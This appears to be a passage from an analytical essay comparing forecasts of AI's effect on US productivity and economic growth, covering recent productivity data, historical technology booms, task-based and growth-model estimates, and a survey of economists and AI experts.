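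Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 has raised productivity by about 16%. A 1.8% average over the decade requires a total rise of 19.5%, so productivity needs to grow by only about 1% a year from now on. If growth fell back to 1.5% now, the decade would average almost 2%. Even if it fell to Gordon's 1.1%, the average would be 1.84% and Brynjolfsson would narrowly win. The 14 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance, which looks low on this arithmetic. He could still lose the bet if there is a recession or large downward revisions.

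In another Metaculus question, *will the annual rate of US labor productivity growth* (2020), 38 forecasters gave a 42% chance that productivity would grow by at least 2% in 2025. The bureau's August 2026 figure for that year was 2.1%. The forecasters leaned slightly the wrong way, but a downward revision of 0.2 points would have made them right.

If Brynjolfsson wins the bet, pessimism about the 2020s will have been wrong, but he could still be wrong about the cause, because the terms don't mention AI.

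### What is behind the faster growth

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's contribution is starting to show. Andrew McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* quotes his claim that the 2025 data mark a move from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve. Rock also expects Brynjolfsson to win, but told McAfee that any AI effect in today's statistics probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Syverson, the third author of the J-curve theory, says it is too early to know where the economy is on the curve.

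The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause of the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates the faster growth from mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out and while AI investment was still small. Growth also didn't pick up as adoption spread. Productivity in the whole business sector grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

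AI could still be contributing now. Productivity is about 3% higher than it would have been if it had grown by 1.5% a year instead of 2.2%. If the 45% of workers who use generative AI were responsible for all of this, each would have to produce about 7% more, which is like saving two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. That is conceivable, but it is a lot for workers who mostly don't use AI every day. In late 2025 Bick, Blandin and Deming used workers' own reports of time saved to estimate that generative AI had raised US productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. This is an upper bound because it assumes that workers turn the time they save into output. They also estimated that productivity had risen about 1.9 points more than its pre-pandemic trend over the same period. About nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had noticed no effect on productivity.

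Syverson compared sectors instead. For each one, he subtracted its contribution to national productivity growth in 2007–19 from its contribution in 2019–25, then checked whether the sectors with the largest improvements were also the heaviest users of AI. They tended to be, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Retail is the main reason, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be chance, but Syverson admits that dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern is statistically risky. Even a clearer result would be weak evidence, because about half of the 2019–25 period came before ChatGPT, and finance or software companies could have improved for other reasons.

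Investment in AI, as distinct from its use, could also explain faster productivity growth. RAND warns that a temporary surge in investment can raise labour productivity without any underlying improvement in innovation. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump in productivity in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy spending on AI. But extra equipment can't explain the whole acceleration, because Syverson finds the same pattern in total factor productivity (TFP), which accounts for the amount of equipment used.

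A third explanation lies in the labour market. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked grew by only 0.1%. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace (*What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026) that hiring had been relatively weak and the labour force was growing slowly. When demand rises, firms can get more from their existing staff for a while, but then they have to hire, and productivity growth slows again. Hiring fewer beginners also raises average output per hour, because it leaves a more experienced workforce. However, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo argued in the same report that the frozen job market might be holding productivity down, since fewer people are moving to jobs that suit them better. Syverson points out that Americans changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates in the pandemic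 years, just before productivity accelerated.

The business cycle can explain one quarter of strong productivity growth better than it can explain four years of it. Even so, the bureau's 1.5% figure for 2007–19 covers a whole cycle, including a deep recession, while the 2.2% figure since 2019 covers an unfinished one.

Revisions explain some but not most of the acceleration. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. This raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% a year to 2.2%. Even the lower figure is half a percentage point above the previous business cycle's rate.

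Most likely, something other than AI started the acceleration and AI has since added to it, by an amount too uncertain to estimate precisely from current data. If growth stays high once hiring recovers, and is highest in the industries that use AI most, the case for a large AI effect will be much stronger.

### Three or four technologies, and no explosions

Forecasters who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies have very few cases to draw on. Syverson's examples are the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer, and others would add steam. He estimates that past booms raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

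Suppose three out of three such technologies produced a boom. The chance of a boom from the next one could still be as low as 37%, because a 37% chance would produce three booms in a row about 5% of the time. Like adoption curves, the record is biased towards successes, since economists are more likely to call a technology general-purpose if it has already transformed the economy.

Delays are even harder to estimate. Electricity took about 40 years from the first generating stations to the productivity surge of the 1920s, and computers took about 25 from the microprocessor to the surge that began in 1995. Counting from ChatGPT, the same delays would put an AI boom between 2047 and the early 2060s. Counting from the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 would bring it forward by ten years. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, though some people infer from them that delays are getting shorter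 and that AI's will be shorter still. The history supports the claim that a long delay is possible and doesn't rule out a boom, but it isn't enough to predict how long the delay will be for a technology that firms can buy by subscription.

The historical record is even less help in forecasting explosive growth, because no past technology has made a modern economy grow by 30% a year. Sceptics can fairly say that this makes such growth unlikely. Supporters reply that no past technology could replace human workers in every task, including research, so the record doesn't test their claim.

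Most forecasts of explosive growth are also for years that haven't arrived yet. GATE's forecast of 30% growth is for 2035, and Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that Elon Musk has speculated about triple-digit growth starting in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't refute either of them, but official statistics will show in 2028 whether GATE's forecast of 23% for 2027 was right. On a smoother path from 3% growth in 2026 to 30% in 2035, the growth rate would double about every 2.7 years, passing 6% before the end of 2028 and 12% in 2031. If growth is still near 3% in 2031, a forecaster who expects 30% by 2035 will have to argue for a very sudden jump.

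## The four methods' forecasts compared

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth use different units, so two of them can look much further apart than they are. Most can be converted to a common measure, the number of percentage points AI adds to annual growth in output per hour.

### A common scale

Some forecasters give a total gain over several years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated in 2024 that AI would leave GDP almost 30% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Dividing 30 by ten gives 3 points a year, which is too high because growth compounds. The correct conversion uses the tenth root:

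1.30^(1/10) = 1.027

That is about 2.7 points a year. Cunningham lists the BIS forecast as 2.5, which corresponds to a total rise of 28%.

Other forecasters predict total factor productivity (TFP), which leaves out gains from extra capital per worker. Cunningham's notes on Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put the long-run gain in output per hour at about 1.5 times the gain in TFP. The OECD's paired estimates for the United States imply about the same ratio.

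Growth modellers usually report total growth, which includes the normal rate. Subtracting that rate, 3% for the world economy, reduces GATE's forecast of 30% to 27 percentage points of extra growth.

According to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the economist Jonathan Haskel makes another forecast by extending recent trends in investment in software, data and research. His central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

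The table lists the main forecasts from lowest to highest. Growth models give total output or income per person, so their rows are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction and date | Extra points a year | Adoption assumed | Can anyone score it before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Tasks | US TFP up 0.66% in ten years | 0.1 | All profitable tasks within ten years | No, too small to detect |
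| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Tasks, with timing from adoption curves | US GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 | Curve from four earlier technologies | Only the adoption curve |
| Jones and Tonetti, business sector | Growth model | US growth per person of 2.5% by 2075 | 0.5 | Pace of automation since 1950 | No |
| US executives | Survey | Productivity up 2.25% by the winter of 2028–29 | 0.75 | Share of firms using AI rises from 69% to 75% (four countries) | Adoption yes, productivity roughly |
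| OECD (2025) | Tasks | Faster US productivity growth for ten years | 0.4–1.3 | Faster than in most other G7 countries | No |
| Haskel | Investment trends | Faster US productivity growth in the long run | Up to 1 | Recent investment trends continue | No |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | Tasks | TFP growth up 0.68 points for ten years | 1.0 | Half of exposed tasks become profitable | No |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | Earlier technologies | Faster productivity growth for ten years | 0.8–1.3 | Boom starts in 2024 | Roughly |
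| Anthropic (2026) | Tasks, from records of use | Faster US productivity growth for ten years | 1.0–1.2 | Universal within ten years | No |
| Goldman Sachs | Tasks, with timing from history | Faster US productivity growth for ten years | Just under 1.5 | The ten years start after widespread adoption | No, the start date is open |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Growth model | Growth of almost 10% by 2040 | 8 | Pace of automation in computing | Yes, growth passes 6% by 2030 |
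| Korinek and Suh | Growth model | Growth of 18% after full automation, 5 or 20 years away | 16 | Immediate | Only the five-year version |
| GATE | Growth model | World growth of about 30% by 2035 | 27 | Immediate | Yes, growth of 23% in 2027 |

The evidence available by 2030 could rule out much of the top of the range but still be little help in telling whether the true figure is 0.1 or 1.

Six of the thirteen rows include a value between 0.75 and 1.3, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because forecasters borrow from one another. The BIS took its main input, 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year, from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, so its result isn't a separate estimate and the table leaves it out. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model start from the same 2023 task ratings, so errors in those ratings would make both forecasts wrong.

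Forecasters also revise their numbers. *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025), quotes an updated abstract in which the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief forecast that AI will add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth. Their range a year earlier was 0.25 to 0.6.

### Two methods in the hands of the same authors

Aghion and Bunel come closest to a controlled comparison of top-down and bottom-up methods because they used one of each to forecast the same decade.

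The top-down estimate assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by about as much as it rose in two earlier booms. In Europe, annual productivity growth rose 1.3 percentage points, from 1.8% in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, when factories were electrifying. In the United States, it rose 0.8 points, from 1.4% in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007, an increase attributed to digital technology.

This calculation attributes all of each acceleration to one technology. Paul David calculated that electric motors could account for only about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing in the 1920s. If one technology likewise accounted for about half of the acceleration in each boom, the range would fall to between 0.4 and 0.65.

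The boom's start date is even less certain. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, and they count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace hand-written rules in AI research. That puts the start in the mid-2020s. Counting from ChatGPT's release would put it in the early 2050s.

The bottom-up estimate uses Acemoglu's formula with three of its four inputs changed. Both the estimate and the table use the 2024 version of his paper.

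| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's main estimate | Their full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Aghion and Bunel make a strong case for raising the second input, the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% assumes that AI gets no cheaper for ten years. They cite an estimate that the cost of computing has been falling by 22% a year, and at that pace about half of exposed tasks would be worth automating within a decade. They get their higher saving by including the programming study that Acemoglu left out of his main estimate, and by using the customer service workers' gain after several months, about 25%,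 instead of the initial 14%.

The tripling of exposure has the largest effect on the estimate but the weakest support. The 60% is a share of jobs, and it comes from an IMF study that rated jobs by the abilities they require instead of the tasks they involve. Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar. With the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 40%, their estimate would be 0.46 points.

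The 0.68 forecast is below the historical range of 0.8 to 1.3 because it is for TFP, while the historical figures are for output per hour. Multiplying 0.68 by 1.5 converts it to output per hour and gives 1.0, which is inside the range.

That doesn't show that either estimate is right. Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 their median, but it comes from one preferred combination of inputs, and the values they consider plausible give estimates that differ by a factor of up to 18. Someone who already believed the historical analogy could easily have picked inputs that produced a matching estimate.

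Top-down methods don't generally predict faster change than bottom-up ones. Jones and Tonetti's top-down business-sector forecast is lower than most task-based forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue from the history of earlier technologies, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. The inputs matter more than the method. Jones and Tonetti get 0.5 points from one version of their model and 8 points from the other.

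Every forecast above 2 points in the table comes from a growth model, because in some of these models machines can replace people almost everywhere. Growth modellers who don't expect that to happen soon get modest forecasts too.

### From the lowest forecast towards the highest

The rest of the spread comes mainly from four assumptions: how much work AI will do and how well, how fast firms will adopt it, how far weak links will hold back output, and whether research will speed up. The next table starts from Acemoglu's inputs in a simplified economy that uses only labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Each new value comes from another forecaster. The third column shows extra annual growth with each change made alone, and the last column shows it with that change and all those above it.

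| Change | Who uses the new value | Changed alone | Added to the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AI does 30% of work, not 4.6% | Aghion and Bunel | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| AI saves 80% of the time, not 27% | Anthropic | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Firms finish adopting in five years, not ten | IMF | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Elasticity of 1, not 0.5 | Anthropic | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Faster research adds one point a year | Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 1.1 | 11.1 |

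What AI can do makes the largest proportional difference. The first two changes multiply the forecast almost thirtyfold, before firms adopt any faster.

Faster adoption brings the gain in output sooner but doesn't make it larger. With the first two changes, output ends up 44% higher whether firms take five or ten years to adopt AI, so a forecaster who misjudges the speed of adoption could still forecast output in 2050 correctly, despite getting the 2030s wrong.

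Changing the elasticity adds only about 0.01 percentage points a year to Acemoglu's forecast, but it adds more than 2.5 points a year when AI saves most of the time spent on nearly a third of all work. Economists can therefore agree on an elasticity and still disagree about whether weak links are important.

All five changes together add 11 points to growth, compared with 27 in GATE, and 10 of those 11 points disappear after five years because they come from a one-off improvement. A higher forecast requires assuming that AI takes over most of the remaining work, as Korinek and Suh do. In their model, growth goes from fast to explosive if research is automated as well.

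A single extra point for research could therefore be far too low, but it could also be too high. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to raise growth permanently by helping to produce ideas, but they give no figure. They note that an AI system can suggest millions of new materials, but scientists still have to test them in the laboratory. They also warn that a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that new AI firms need, which could keep out competitors and hold growth down.

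AI Frontiers attributes the differences between forecasts to similar causes: which tasks AI can do, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. It uses Goldman Sachs and the OECD to illustrate the dispute about institutions, but their forecasts also differ because Goldman's economists assume that AI can take over some tasks completely, while the OECD's assume a 30% saving. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that sceptics were ahead, partly because Census Bureau data showed adoption below 10% in most industries. That figure seems to come from the bureau's older, narrower question. The national rate was about 20% by then.

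Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and largely agree about the economics. The table partly supports him, because different assumptions about AI's abilities are the main reason Acemoglu's forecast differs from the task-based forecasts near 1 point. But his view explains the gap between those forecasts and GATE much less convincingly. In a survey of experts that held AI's abilities fixed, most respondents still expected growth far below 30%.

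### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with proven records of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They asked each group to forecast US growth, both overall and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in days or months, and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth and the average chance it gave the rapid scenario.

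| Group | Chance of rapid progress | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% forecast is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are close to 2%. The economists' median forecast for growth in output per hour in 2025–29 was 2.0% a year with slow AI progress and 3.2% with rapid progress. This 1.2-point difference is smaller than Goldman Sachs's estimate, which assumes far less capable AI.

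The economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion to explain why such powerful AI would change growth so little. Many pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some expected people to remain the bottleneck in parts of the economy, or firms to need years to fit new tools into their work. Others thought shortages of energy, chips and data centres would limit how widely firms could use AI, however good it was. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to cancel out some of the gains.

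These are reasonable grounds for expecting a delay before 2030, but they give less support to a forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, when firms would have had nearly twenty years to adopt AI that already outperformed most workers. The economists were also less sure about that period, and their median 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%.

To test Cunningham's claim, Karger and colleagues split up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. They found that 79% of it came from individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario. Disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario made up 16%, and disagreement about which scenario was likely made up only 0.3%. This is good evidence about the economists who took part, but weaker evidence about the people who made the boldest forecasts, who may have in mind AI well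 beyond the rapid scenario. Two people may also have pictured different abilities when they read the same description.

The survey has other weaknesses. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and used answers from 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the researchers had tried to recruit. Weighting the answers to match the economists invited lowered the rapid-scenario forecast for the late 2040s from 4.0% to 3.5%. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled forecasts towards those rates.

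AI has already passed some of the limits in the slow scenario. In that scenario, AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but OpenAI's models proved several long-open mathematical results in 2026. The scenario also has AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks of a day or more, so they have probably reached that milestone or come close.

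In the moderate scenario, AI can do much more, including almost all programming jobs of up to five days. There is little sign that it can do this yet. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though these may be harder than typical freelance jobs. Robots are further behind. The slow scenario includes robots that can load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, but AI Frontiers reported in May 2026 that robots still struggled with washing dishes and folding laundry. Many respondents had expected faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

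Faster progress would change the economists' growth forecast surprisingly little. Weighting their medians for 2025–29 by the chances they gave each scenario reproduces their overall forecast:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

If the economists ruled out the slow scenario and raised the probabilities of the other two in proportion, their forecast would be 2.8%. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, it would be only 3.3%. News about what AI can do therefore can't change their forecast much. For a larger change, they would have to see firms using AI faster than they expect.

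The median economist also expects workers to use generative AI in 10% of their working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. If AI progress is rapid, the forecast for 2030 rises to 24%. For 2050, the figures are 40% and 62%. Checking the 2030 forecast doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without AI, unlike checking most of the growth forecasts. Surveys could show well before 2030 whether use is on course to exceed it.
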